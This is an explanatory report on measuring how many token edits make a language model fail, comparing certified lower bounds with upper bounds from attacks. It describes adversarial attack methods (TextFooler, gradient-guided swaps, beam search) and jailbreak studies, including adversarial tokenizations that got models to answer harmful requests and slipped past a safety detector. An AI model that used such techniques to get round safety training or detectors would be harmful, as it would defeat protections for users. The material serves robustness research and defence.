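# Upper and lower bounds on a language model's distance to failure under token edits

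## What is the distance to failure, and what does it mean to bracket it?

A language model's distance to failure on a given input text is the smallest number of edits to that text that makes the model fail. If changing one word is enough, the distance is 1. If the model handles every text that differs in up to three words but fails on some text that differs in four, the distance is 4. The measure comes from research on image classifiers, where an edit is a small change to the pixels. In both cases, it measures how much the input has to change, whether through an attack or by accident, before the model fails.

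Nobody can compute the distance to failure for most systems of practical size, so researchers bracket it. A search that finds a failing text four edits away shows that the distance is at most 4. A proof that no text within one edit fails shows that it is at least 2. The distance is therefore 2, 3 or 4.

### Tokens, scores and margins

Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, usually words or parts of words, from a fixed list called the vocabulary. *The Life of a Token* (2026) puts common vocabulary sizes between tens of thousands and a few hundred thousand tokens. *Solar Open Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 32,768 for Mistral Large 2 and 200,019 for OpenAI's gpt-oss. The model replaces each token with its embedding, a vector of numbers that represents the token in all later computation. Infinitely many points between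 two tokens' vectors correspond to no token, and some proofs have to cover those points too.

The easiest system to analyse is a text classifier, which sorts texts into a fixed set of classes, such as favourable and unfavourable film reviews. It computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. The margin is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. Suppose a favourable review of 20 tokens scores 2.5 for "favourable" and −0.5 for "unfavourable". The margin is 3.0, so the classifier can misclassify an edited version of the review only if the edits reduce the margin by at least 3.0.

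### The definition

Write F for the failure set, the set of all inputs on which the system does the thing that is to be ruled out. For the review classifier, F holds every text whose margin is zero or less, with the original review's class still counted as the correct one. (That convention makes sense only while the edits leave the meaning alone.) The distance to failure of an input x is then a minimum over F:

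d(x, F) = min { dist(x, x′) : x′ in F }

Here dist can be any measure of how far apart two inputs are. The simplest one for text is the substitution distance, the number of positions at which two token sequences of equal length differ. If F contains no sequence of the same length as the input, the distance from the input to F is infinite.

Distance to failure on text is counted in whole edits. An input that passes its own test lies outside F, so its distance is at least 1. A single run of the model establishes this, and a larger lower bound is needed to add any information. With images, a pixel can change by an arbitrarily small amount, so the same run gives a lower bound of only 0. If one substitution turns a passing text into a failing one, the distance is exactly 1.

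### What counts as evidence for each bound

A single example is enough to give an upper bound. If x′ is in F and differs from x in seven tokens, then d(x, F) ≤ 7, because d(x, F) is the smallest distance from x to any member of F. The bound holds however the example was found, and anyone with access to the model can check it by running the model on x′.

A lower bound is a claim about every nearby input. For the review with margin 3.0, suppose it is proved that each substitution lowers the margin by at most 0.8, regardless of its position or what other substitutions are made. Three substitutions then lower the margin by at most 2.4, which leaves at least 0.6, so no text within three substitutions fails. The certified radius, the largest distance within which the method has proved that no failure exists, is 3. The nearest failure must therefore be at least four substitutions away, which makes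 the lower bound 4. Together with the failing text at seven substitutions, this gives the bracket 4 ≤ d(x, F) ≤ 7.

The same reasoning works for continuous inputs. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), Weng, Zhang and colleagues proved that the margin divided by its Lipschitz constant is a lower bound on the distance to failure. The Lipschitz constant caps how much the margin can change per unit of distance. When there are several rival classes, the bound is the smallest of their ratios. A valid cap is hard to compute for a large network, so the researchers estimated it from the steepest slope at randomly sampled points and called the resulting score CLEVER.

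Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample puts a staircase function, which rounds each input up to the nearest step, in front of a fragile network. The slope is then zero at almost every sampled point, so the CLEVER score rates the network as highly robust, though it is about as fragile as before.

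A failed attack may also mean only that the search missed an edit that works. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested three models with a strong automated attack on 50 harmful requests. With most defences that involve no randomness, the models refused almost none of the requests. With defences that randomly alter the prompt, they refused between 62% and 88%. The researchers still expected the true robustness of these randomized defences to be low, because the attack could append 20 tokens, which they considered enough to make a harmful request look harmless. They suspected that the randomness had merely obstructed the search.

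Even thorough testing can miss a failure. Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, built a tiny network with two numerical inputs and altered its weights to remove a skill. The skill appeared to be gone on all 40,401 inputs in a test grid and on 300 random inputs. A solver, a program that analyses the network's equations, then found an input on which the skill survived, in a band 0.0006 wide between grid points 0.002 apart. They also proved that no finite, deterministic set of queries to a network can certify such a removal over a continuous region, even if each query depends on earlier answers. The theorem does not cover randomised testing or methods that inspect the weights.

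A failed proof is just as uninformative. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, describe a verifier as a program that can return true, false or unknown when asked whether a region is free of failures. It is sound if it never certifies a region that contains a failure, and complete if, given enough time, it certifies every region that is free of them. A lower bound needs a sound verifier. Completeness alone is of little use because, as Szász and colleagues point out, a program that searches for failures and returns "true" whenever it finds none is complete. Soundness alone can also be useless, since a program that never certifies anything is sound.

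An "unknown" from a sound but incomplete verifier may mean that a failure exists, or only that the approximations were too coarse. Uddin and colleagues narrow their brackets by repeated halving and count a solver timeout as a failed proof attempt. The lower end of the interval is then still a valid bound, but the upper end is not, because no failing input has been found within that distance.

### Why nobody tries every edit

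In text, unlike in images, the possible substitutions form a finite set, so checking all of them would be both a proof and the strongest possible attack. This is practical for narrow kinds of edit. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) counted 2,951 variants of a short sentence with up to three typing errors, each replacing a letter with a neighbour on the keyboard.

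Free choice of tokens is another matter. A prompt of n tokens with a vocabulary of V has C(n, k) × (V − 1)^k variants that differ in exactly k positions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k positions out of n. For 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000:

| Substitutions | Variants | Time at 1,000 texts per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999,980 | 17 minutes |
| 2 | about 475 billion | 15 years |
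| 3 | about 140 million billion | 4.5 million years |

Brute force can therefore raise the lower bound on a short prompt from 1 to 2 in a few hours. A cluster a thousand times faster would check every pair of edits in under six days, but would need about 4,500 years to check every triple. Larger vocabularies increase the number of edits to check. With the 200,019 tokens of gpt-oss, there are 7.6 trillion pairs.

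Finding the exact distance is NP-hard even for networks built from ReLUs, simple units that pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. This means that no known algorithm keeps the running time manageable in the worst case as networks grow. Approximating the distance can be hard too. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) measured distance as the sum of the absolute changes to the input. They proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of 0.99 ln n for a network of n neurons, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. These results concern the worst case, so good bounds may still be possible for particular networks.

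### From images to text

The idea goes back to Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* looked for the image closest to a given one that a network would assign to a chosen wrong class. They called this a "minimum distortion" function, noted that computing it exactly is hard, and approximated it instead. Their failing images became known as adversarial examples. By 2018 the quantity had two names. Weng, Zhang and colleagues defined "minimum adversarial distortion" together with its upper and lower bounds. Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, called it the "maximum safe radius" and gave a method that tightens both bounds step by step. The method's guarantees assume distances that vary smoothly and do not extend to the substitution distance, the natural one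 for text.

On a small enough network, the lower and upper bounds can be brought almost together. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini, Katz and colleagues applied a sound and complete solver to a classifier of handwritten digits with fewer than 100 hidden neurons. They started with 0 as the lower bound and the distance of an attack's best example as the upper bound. At each step the solver checked whether any failure lay within a distance between the two, and the answer either lowered the upper bound or raised the lower one, until the gap fell below 0.001. When distance meant the largest change to any one pixel, the attack had come within about 12% of the true minimum on average in the searches that finished, though in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's best. For the normally trained network, the solver finished only 38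 of 90 such searches, and 6 of 90 when distance meant the sum of all pixel changes.

Without a complete solver, we know only that the exact distance lies between the two bounds. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compared these bounds on ten images of digits. The certified lower bounds were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the attack's upper bounds, except on networks trained to be provably robust. We can't tell from such a gap whether the attack was weak or the proof was loose.

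La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, applied the safe radius to text and computed both bounds for reviews and news items. They measure distance between embeddings, so a radius of 0.05 does not translate into a number of words. They describe the radius both as the distance to the nearest text in another class and as the size of the largest safe region. These two descriptions agree in a continuous space but differ by one when edits are counted, as 3 and 4 did for the film review, so comparing published figures for text requires knowing which one a paper reports.

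### When two numbers form a bracket

A lower and an upper bound for the same input bracket the distance to failure only if they concern the same system, distance measure and failure set. Otherwise, the lower bound can exceed the upper bound without contradiction.

It is easy to prove a bound for a system other than the one that runs, because most proofs treat a network as a function on exact real numbers, while computers round. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tampered with a digit classifier so that its rounding errors grew about a million times larger, with almost no loss of accuracy. A certifier with formally verified code still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, and for 24 of those Murray found an image inside the certified radius that the running network classified differently. The same search on three unmodified networks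 found no such case at the usual radii, so the problem looks small for models of this kind that nobody has tampered with. A much larger mismatch arises with smoothed models, which average a base model's outputs over many randomly altered copies of the input, because a lower bound for the smoothed model does not necessarily hold for the base model.

A single paper can use more than one distance and more than one failure set. Chen and colleagues certify one safety detector, a classifier that decides whether a prompt is harmful, to an average radius of 2.02 substitutions anywhere in the prompt. They certify another to 6.41, but that certificate covers only changes to tokens in a padded region. They judge their attacks by whether a word-matching rule classes the model's response as a refusal. The model can refuse a harmful prompt that the detector misses, so the attack results and the certificates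 describe different failure sets.

A mismatch between the allowed edits and the edits a proof or search covers can be harmless, but only in one direction for each bound. A lower bound still holds if the proof covers more inputs than necessary. Huang and colleagues rely on this when they verify a larger, simpler region that contains all the real edits. A proof that covers only synonyms gives no lower bound for arbitrary substitutions. An upper bound still holds if the search tried only some of the allowed edits.

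Attacks and proofs swap roles when the quantity being bounded is the change in a model's output. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) fix the set of allowed inputs and ask how much the output can change within that set. The change an attack achieves is a lower bound on the maximum, and a proof gives an upper bound.

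| Quantity | A successful attack gives | A proof gives | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest failure | upper bound | lower bound | La Malfa and colleagues |
| Share of inputs with no failure within a fixed radius | upper bound | lower bound | Chen and colleagues |
| Largest change of output within a fixed radius | lower bound | upper bound | Schwinn and colleagues |

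## What counts as one edit to a text?

The upper and lower bounds have to use the same measure of distance between texts, and researchers use at least four. They count substituted tokens, count edits of any kind, count replacements from a list of synonyms, or measure the distance between embeddings. Changing one word can count as one step on the first measure and four on the second, and the third may not allow it at all.

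### Four distances on one sentence

If a toy tokenizer makes each word one token, the substitution distance from "the film was good" to "the film was great" is 1. The distance from "the film was good" to "the film was not good" is infinite, because substitutions can't change the number of tokens, and the new text has five instead of four.

Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, handles texts of different lengths. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, define it step by step. Write a′ for the sequence a without its first symbol:

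- If one sequence is empty, lev(a, b) is the length of the other.
- If the first symbols agree, lev(a, b) = lev(a′, b′).
- Otherwise, lev(a, b) = 1 + min { lev(a′, b), lev(a, b′), lev(a′, b′) }.

The three terms in the last line stand for a deletion, an insertion and a substitution. The symbols can be tokens or characters, and the choice changes the number of edits. Adding "not" takes one token edit but four character edits, counting the space.

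A synonym list fixes in advance which words may replace which. For example, it might allow "fine" or "great" in place of "good". An edited text's distance from the original is the number of words replaced, and any text that these replacements cannot produce is infinitely far away.

To illustrate embedding distance, suppose each token's vector has just two numbers, though real vectors are much longer: (1.0, 1.0) for "good", (1.3, 1.1) for "fine", (1.6, 1.2) for "great" and (1.1, 0.8) for "bad". If distance means the largest difference in any one number, "great" is 0.6 from "good", while "bad" is only 0.2 from it.

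| New text | Token substitutions | Token edits | Character edits | Synonym replacements | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the film was great | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| the film was bad | 1 | 1 | 3 | infinite | 0.2 |
| the film was not good | infinite | 1 | 4 | infinite | undefined |
| the film was gopd | infinite | 3 | 1 | infinite | undefined |
| the film was good, with "good" cut into "go" and "od" | infinite | 2 | 0 | infinite | undefined |

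Bounds under some of these measures also hold under others. As long as each word is one token, k synonym replacements are also k token substitutions, and k token substitutions are at most k token edits. A failing text three synonym replacements away therefore gives an upper bound of 3 on all three distances. Certificates carry over in the opposite direction, so a proof covering every text within three token edits also covers every text within three substitutions or three synonym replacements.

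No such rule converts a certificate for character edits into one for token edits. Abad Rocamora and colleagues certify some news items up to a character edit distance of 2, using a method explained in a later section. For "the film was good", a certificate of that size would not cover replacing "good" with "great" or "bad", because either replacement takes more than two character edits.

### One string, several token sequences

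Mistyping "good" as "gopd" changes one character but replaces one token with three. This happens because byte-pair encoding, the usual method of tokenization, starts from single characters or bytes and joins neighbouring pieces using a fixed, ordered list of merges learned from a large body of text. Suppose the list is g + o, then o + d, then go + od. The word "good" becomes "go", "o", "d", then "go", "od", and finally "good". In "gopd" only the first merge applies, which leaves "go", "p" and "d".

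The intermediate pieces stay in the vocabulary, so the same word can also be cut in ways the tokenizer never produces. A string of n characters has up to 2^(n−1) cuts, which is 65,536 for the 17 characters of "the film was good". *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) gives an example from Meta's Llama 3, whose tokenizer cuts "penguin" into "p" and "enguin" but also has "peng" and "uin" in its vocabulary.

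A model can fail on one tokenization of a string and not on another. Geh and colleagues searched for ways to split harmful requests into tokens that would make three open models comply, without changing any characters. They scored each response from 0 to 1 by how fully it answered the request. On a standard set of harmful requests, the average score rose from 0.023 to 0.275 for Llama 3, from 0.020 to 0.150 for Gemma 2 and from 0.015 to 0.214 for OLMo 2. The safety detector LlamaGuard missed 3.3% of the requests with the standard tokenization and 16.2% with the tokenizations found for Llama 3, although the search had not targeted the detector. The researchers suspect that models learn the meaning of many tokenizations during pretraining, while the much smaller safety training mainly affects the standard one.

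If a system accepts token sequences, an input that passes its own test is at least one token edit from failure, but its distance in characters can be 0, because the failing input may be the same string tokenized differently. A service that accepts only strings avoids this problem because its own tokenizer splits the text. Anyone running an open model can choose the tokens directly. Converting them back to text and tokenizing again removes most of that freedom, though Geh and colleagues point out that this can lose information when different tokens stand for the same string. They counted 8,381 pairs of such tokens in Gemma 2's vocabulary and 309,862 in Llama 3's.

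Random tokenizations do far less damage than the worst ones. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) split the questions of 20 benchmarks into tokens at random. On average, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama-3.1-8B 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B 73.1%. When every word was split into single characters, they kept 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%, respectively. A nonstandard tokenization can also improve accuracy. When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits of long numbers in threes from the right instead of from the left, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

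*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) tested models in many languages and found that Llama-3.1-8B lost an average of 23.7% of its normal performance when text was split into tokens in non-standard ways. Qwen3-8B lost 11.4% and Gemma-3-12B lost 9.9%. The losses were larger in languages whose words the tokenizer splits into more pieces.

Training on random cuts helps considerably. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about the letters in words, such as counting them. With standard tokenization, it answered 94% correctly. Random cuts lowered that by 29.8 percentage points, and a search for the most damaging cuts lowered it to 6.1%. After fine-tuning on randomly cut text, the model scored 69.6% under the same kind of search,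 and its accuracy with standard tokenization stayed about the same. The search tried only local changes and may have missed more damaging cuts, so 69.6% is an upper bound on the share of questions the model answers correctly under every cut.

### What a region around an embedding contains

La Malfa and colleagues' safe radii, such as 0.05, are distances between embeddings. To turn a radius r into a statement about words, look up which vocabulary items lie within r of the original word w:

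N(w, r) = { v in the vocabulary : ‖e(v) − e(w)‖ ≤ r }

Here e(v) is the embedding of v. If a proof rules out failure at every point within r of w's vector while the rest of the text stays fixed, then replacing w with any word in N(w, r) cannot cause a failure. If the proof allows for the vectors at all positions moving by up to r at once, it covers all combinations of such replacements.

In the toy example, a radius of 0.1 around "good" contains no other word, so the certificate is correct but adds nothing about real texts beyond what a single run of the model had already shown. A radius of 0.4 includes "fine" and "bad" but not "great". Including both synonyms requires a radius of 0.6, which also includes "bad". An accurate classifier should change its answer on "bad", so no sound verifier can certify that region.

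The lower bound on the substitution distance rises from 1 to 2 only if the radius at every position reaches the farthest item in the vocabulary. An attack can find a failing point between two words' vectors, but that point corresponds to no text, so it gives no upper bound on any distance counted in edits.

A region can be centred away from the original word. The smallest box containing "good", "fine" and "great" runs from 1.0 to 1.6 in the first number and from 1.0 to 1.2 in the second, which leaves "bad" outside. Many proofs use synonym lists because they allow small boxes like this one. Abad Rocamora and colleagues show that if any token may replace any other, the box at every position must stretch from the lowest to the highest value in the vocabulary. A box also cannot restrict changes to one position at a time, so even a box meant for a single substitution contains every sentence of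 the same length.

In *NLP verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) measured the mismatch between such regions and real sentences, which they call the embedding gap. They used two datasets, one of questions asking whether the user is talking to a robot and one of medical queries. A language model turned each whole sentence into one vector, and the proofs covered only the small classifier that sorted these vectors.

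A verifier certified up to 99.60% of the boxes of radius 0.005 around the sentences. But these boxes captured the fewest of the edited sentences that Casadio and colleagues generated, and the researchers warn that such a box may contain no valid sentence except the one at its centre. Boxes ten times as wide captured up to 48% of the edited sentences, but the verifier could certify at most about 5% of these wider boxes.

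Drawing each box around a sentence and several edited versions of it gave a better trade-off. Boxes based on word-level edits captured 47.67% of the new sentences, and boxes based on rephrasings by a language model captured 28.74%. A complete verifier certified up to 66.83% of the boxes drawn around edited sentences. A single box around the whole class captured only 3% more than the word-level boxes, although its volume was 19 orders of magnitude larger. These percentages probably overstate how well the method works, since the new sentences came partly from the same automatic edits used to draw the boxes. Real users may phrase their questions quite differently.

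One can list all the words in a region by going through the vocabulary, but not all the sentences, because the embedding cannot be run backwards. One can only embed a given sentence and check whether it falls inside a certified box. Casadio and colleagues therefore also tested whether any boxes contained sentences of the wrong class. This happened in five of twelve experiments and affected at most 0.09% of the boxes. One such sentence was a shortened version of "Are you a chump?", which fell among the questions about being a robot.

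### When the edit changes the right answer

So far, this report has defined the failure set using the original text's correct class for every edited text. If changing one token turns a favourable review into "the film was bad", a classifier that calls the result unfavourable counts as failing at distance 1, although its answer is right. So an accurate classifier cannot have a certified radius above 0 on the original review if all token substitutions count as edits. The radius is similarly limited for harmful requests, since a few edits can make them harmless.

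For an upper bound, someone only has to read one failing text and confirm that the original answer still applies. Nobody can read every text in the region covered by a lower bound, so researchers restrict the edits in advance and hope that the permitted ones preserve the answer. Synonym lists do not guarantee this. Casadio and colleagues give the example of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, where changing "good" to "best" can change the correct answer. They also excluded negation from their medical edits, because "no pain when straightening knee" is a different query from the original.

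They then had two people compare 290 original sentences with edited versions containing typos, word changes or rephrasings. One annotator judged that about 88% of the edited versions kept their class and the other about 85%, but they often disagreed about which ones. Their agreement score was 0.29, where 1 would be perfect, and the researchers rated it below satisfactory. Both agreed that one edited question about computers and feelings was close in meaning to the original but belonged to a different class. The edit had changed "you" to "it", so the question was no longer about the chatbot.

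Error rates of this size matter when a classifier is otherwise good. If it changes its answer on 20 of 100 edited texts, and 12 to 15 of the 100 edits changed the text's true class, most of its apparent failures could be correct responses.

Tran (2026), in *perturber*, tested a larger catalogue of edits, using a language model to judge whether 313 pairs of texts meant the same. The judge accepted all the formatting changes and 74% of the word-level edits, which included typos, dropped words and synonyms. Its average acceptance rate was 67% for all edits intended to preserve meaning and 15% for a control group of edits meant to change the content. The 67% depends partly on how strictly one defines meaning, because the judge often counted added emotion as a changed message. Larger edits were somewhat less likely to preserve meaning (the correlation between edit distance and the judge's verdict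 was −0.37), but the number of edits was a poor guide to whether an answer should stay the same.

Some failures remain after this check. Tran lists multiple-choice science questions that models answered correctly until an edit such as a doubled space or a typo, and the judge confirmed that the meaning was unchanged. Where the only edit is one extra space, the distance to failure is exactly 1 character. Average accuracy can hide such cases. Swapping easily confused words changed around fifty of each model's answers but left its overall score almost unchanged, because new errors and accidental corrections nearly cancelled out.

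## How does an attack bound the distance from above?

The fewer edits a failing text contains, the tighter the upper bound it gives. For a text classifier, the ideal attack would solve this problem:

minimise dist(x, x′) subject to margin(x′) ≤ 0

Here x is the original text and x′ the edited one. An exact solution would give the distance to failure, but most attacks try to solve the easier problem of finding any x′ whose margin is zero or less. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022) distinguish the two problems in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*. Finding the failing text with the fewest substitutions is NP-hard. An attack built for the easier problem may return seven edits when two would be enough.

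### Replacing the most important words first

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced a widely used attack called TextFooler, which needs only the classifier's scores. It works as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the correct class's score falls. If the deletion changes the classifier's answer, add the rise in the new class's score.
2. Sort the words by this importance score and drop function words such as "the" and "when".
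3. For the most important word, collect up to 50 near-synonyms with the same part of speech. Discard any that change the sentence's meaning too much, according to a separate similarity model.
4. If any of the remaining words makes the classifier fail, return the one that best preserves the meaning and stop. Otherwise, keep the replacement that lowers the correct class's score the most, and repeat step 3 with the next word.

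This is a greedy search, which takes the option that looks best at each step and never revisits earlier choices. It keeps a replacement even if the score drops only slightly, so the final text can contain edits that contributed almost nothing.

The tests used BERT, a Google language model with 110 million parameters that researchers often adapt into a classifier. On film reviews averaging 20 words, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing 16.7% of the words, or about three per review. It changed about nine words in news items averaging 43 words and about 13 in reviews averaging 215.

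The order in which an attack tries the words affects the bound. *BERT-ATTACK* (2020) tested this with a similar attack on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The attack changed 8.8% of the words when it started with the most important ones, 12.2% in random order and 15.0% when it started with the least important. It also succeeded less often in the last two cases. The classifier was the same throughout, so the differences come only from the quality of the search.

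### When greedy search uses too many edits

Suppose a review calls a film warm, funny and clever, and a classifier rates it as favourable with a margin of 2.0. Each of the three adjectives has one permitted synonym. The margin after each combination of replacements is:

| Words replaced | Margin |
|---|---|
| none | 2.0 |
| "warm" | 1.1 |
| "funny" | 1.3 |
| "clever" | 1.4 |
| "warm" and "funny" | 0.5 |
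| "warm" and "clever" | 0.6 |
| "funny" and "clever" | −0.1 |
| all three | −1.0 |

A greedy search replaces "warm" first because that lowers the margin the most. It then replaces "funny", which brings the margin to 0.5, and finally "clever", so its upper bound is 3. But replacing only "funny" and "clever" is enough to cause a failure, and no single replacement is, so the distance is 2.

Greedy search fails to find the smallest number of edits here because the effects of the replacements interact. Either "funny" or "clever" alone is enough for the classifier to give a favourable rating, so replacing only one of them appears to achieve little. If the effects added up, always taking the largest reduction would give the fewest edits. TextFooler can use more edits than necessary even without such interactions, because it ranks words by the effect of deleting them, which may differ from the effect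 of replacing them with the available synonyms.

One remedy is to undo unneeded edits after the attack succeeds. The attacker restores one original word, runs the classifier again, and keeps the restoration if the classifier is still wrong. In the example, restoring "warm" leaves a margin of −0.1, so the upper bound falls from 3 to 2 after one extra run. Restoring either of the other words as well would make the classifier correct again, so the process stops.

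Undoing edits can also miss a smaller set of edits that works. Suppose a fourth word had a synonym that greedy search preferred at the third step, and that all three edits in the resulting text were necessary. The upper bound would then stay at 3, although replacing "funny" and "clever" would still be enough. To find that pair, the search has to consider an edited text that doesn't include the first greedy choice.

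An attack can use tree search to look for a failing text. The original text is the root of the tree, and each branch adds one edit. If the search examines every text at one level before moving to the next, the first failure it finds is the nearest one. But the tree soon becomes too large to search fully. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) reports a median of 10^31 possible combinations of substitutions for long film reviews. Beam search therefore keeps only a fixed number of promising texts at each level. With a beam of two, the search in the example keeps the text without "warm" and the text without "funny", then finds the failing pair of edits at the next level.

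Yang and colleagues designed a search of this type to use few substitutions, and called it pseudo-dynamic programming. At each step it looks ahead for the position where a change would do the most damage, then tries every synonym there on each text it has kept. It also tries the original word, so a text can pass through a step without gaining an edit. The search keeps only the best few texts, so it isn't guaranteed to find the minimum, as it would be if it kept them all.

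They compared it with TextFooler and a particle-swarm search, which moves a group of candidate texts towards the best ones found so far. All three could choose from the same five synonyms per word, and a success counted only if it changed less than a quarter of the text. The results for BERT on 1,000 long film reviews were:

| Search | Successful attacks | Average share of words replaced |
|---|---|---|
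| TextFooler | 714 | 8.47% |
| Particle swarm | 871 | 4.31% |
| Pseudo-dynamic programming | 899 | 2.87% |

TextFooler's upper bounds were therefore about three times as high on average. The true gap may be larger, because the averages cover only successful attacks, and the new search also succeeded on reviews where TextFooler failed. The new search made strictly fewer substitutions than both other methods on 498 reviews, and neither of the others had the fewest on any review without a tie. The gap was smaller on short reviews, where the new search replaced 11.80% of the words and TextFooler replaced 13.96%, because there is less room for wasted edits when two or three are enough.

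In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) used beam search to attack three classifiers. Their search can replace a word, delete it or leave it unchanged. It kept up to 60 candidate texts per level and tried up to 80 replacements for a word. It succeeded on 97% of the texts overall, and about 36% of the successes replaced only one word, the minimum possible. In news articles averaging 314 words, it changed 4.8% of the words, or about 15.

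The method still doesn't return the text with the fewest edits. It collects several failing texts and picks the one that a similarity model rates closest in meaning to the original. Even so, human judges found that only 7% of a sample of these texts preserved the original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. In one case, "Rage Against the Machine stopped being together" became "stopped being pants". The sample came from one fact-checking dataset, and nearly all of it targeted the classifier that was hardest to fool, so the share that preserves meaning may be higher elsewhere. If the edits also changed the correct answer, the edited text gives no upper bound.

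### Estimating a swap from the gradient

The searches described so far have to run the classifier on every replacement they consider. Someone with access to the model's internals can estimate the effects of all replacements at once. Let L be the loss, a number that rises as the model becomes less confident in the correct answer. Its gradient ∇L with respect to a token's embedding shows how steeply the loss changes in each direction from that point. The estimated effect of swapping one token for another is:

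change in loss ≈ (e_new − e_old) · ∇L

Here e_old and e_new are the two tokens' embeddings. The dot multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results.

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced this estimate for changing characters in news items. Ranking every possible swap takes one run of the model and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. For the 20-token prompt from the first section, this replaces 17 minutes of testing.

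The formula assumes that the slope at the old token stays the same all the way to the new one. In the toy embeddings from the previous section, "good" is at (1.0, 1.0), "fine" at (1.3, 1.1) and "great" at (1.6, 1.2). If the gradient at "good" is (2, −1), the estimates are:

- "fine": 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.5
- "great": 0.6 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.0

"Great" lies in the same direction as "fine" but twice as far away, so its estimated change in loss is twice as large, whatever the gradient is. The true loss might rise on the way to "fine" and then fall, so that swapping in "great" makes the classifier more confident. An attack that relied on the estimate would then choose "great" when "fine" was the better swap. With a staircase function like Goodfellow's in front of the network, the gradient gives an estimate of zero for every swap.

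*White-to-Black* (2019) notes that the estimate "is not guaranteed to be correct" and uses it only to make a shortlist. The search then runs the model on each shortlisted text, which is slower but gives the exact effect. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, also test the most promising swaps on the classifier, but they estimate the effects of swaps by replacing each word in turn with a neutral mask token and computing the gradient there. Their estimate takes one pass per word of the sentence instead of one in total.

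To choose several edits, Ebrahimi and colleagues recompute the gradient after each change and add up the estimates in a beam search. They allowed changes to at most 10% of the characters and needed to change 4.18% on average. For some news items, a single change was enough. Changing "mood" to "mooP" made the classifier label a story about a South African township as science and technology. Beam search did better than greedy search, especially when the classifier had to be confident in its wrong answer.

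Replacing whole words in film reviews with close synonyms caused failures much less often. The attack found only 41 failures with one or two replacements, about 2% of the sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly.

### Gradient-guided and random changes

In *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), Chan, Liu and colleagues tested gradient-guided swaps on four GPT-2 models and two Qwen2.5 models, all small by 2026 standards. They chose positions at random in 300 passages of Wikipedia text, used the gradient to shortlist 50 tokens for each position, and kept the token that raised the loss most. For comparison, they put randomly drawn tokens in the same positions. The loss measures how badly the model predicts each next token. GPT-2's loss on the unedited text was 3.92.

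| Model | Tokens changed | Loss, gradient-guided | Loss, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | up to 5% | 5.38 | 4.81 |
| GPT-2 | up to 30% | 11.03 | 8.52 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | up to 5% | 4.48 | 3.92 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | up to 30% | 9.80 | 8.61 |

Gradient-guided changes did more damage to all six models. They also changed the generated text more. At the lower edit rate, the difference was about 0.25, compared with 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1.

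Much of this advantage seems to come from trying out the candidates rather than from the gradient itself. When Chan and colleagues used only the gradient's top choice for GPT-2 at the 30% rate, the loss was 8.91, barely above the 8.52 for random tokens. With a shortlist of 100, it reached 11.65, though the attack with one candidate may also have made fewer edits, because it accepts only swaps that raise the loss. They didn't test and select the random tokens in this way, so the experiment doesn't show how well 50 random candidates per position would have done.

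The experiment also gives no upper bound on the distance to failure. It fixes the share of tokens that may change and measures the damage, but it doesn't define a level of loss that counts as failure.

Random edits are also a poor way to find classifiers' failures. Yang and colleagues found failing texts for 89.9% of the long reviews they attacked. But when they replaced up to a quarter of the words with random synonyms, BERT classified more than 90% of the edited versions correctly for about nine out of ten reviews. Many texts therefore have a failure nearby, but failures make up a small share of the nearby texts.

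### What a fixed budget shows

Many attacks only have to succeed within a maximum number of edits. *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to propose damaging replacements for the K most influential tokens in a text. The training rewards lowering the classifier's confidence and preserving the original meaning, but not using fewer edits. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the attack reduced BERT's accuracy to about 2% within 20 queries per text. For nearly all the texts, the distance in tokens is therefore at most K.

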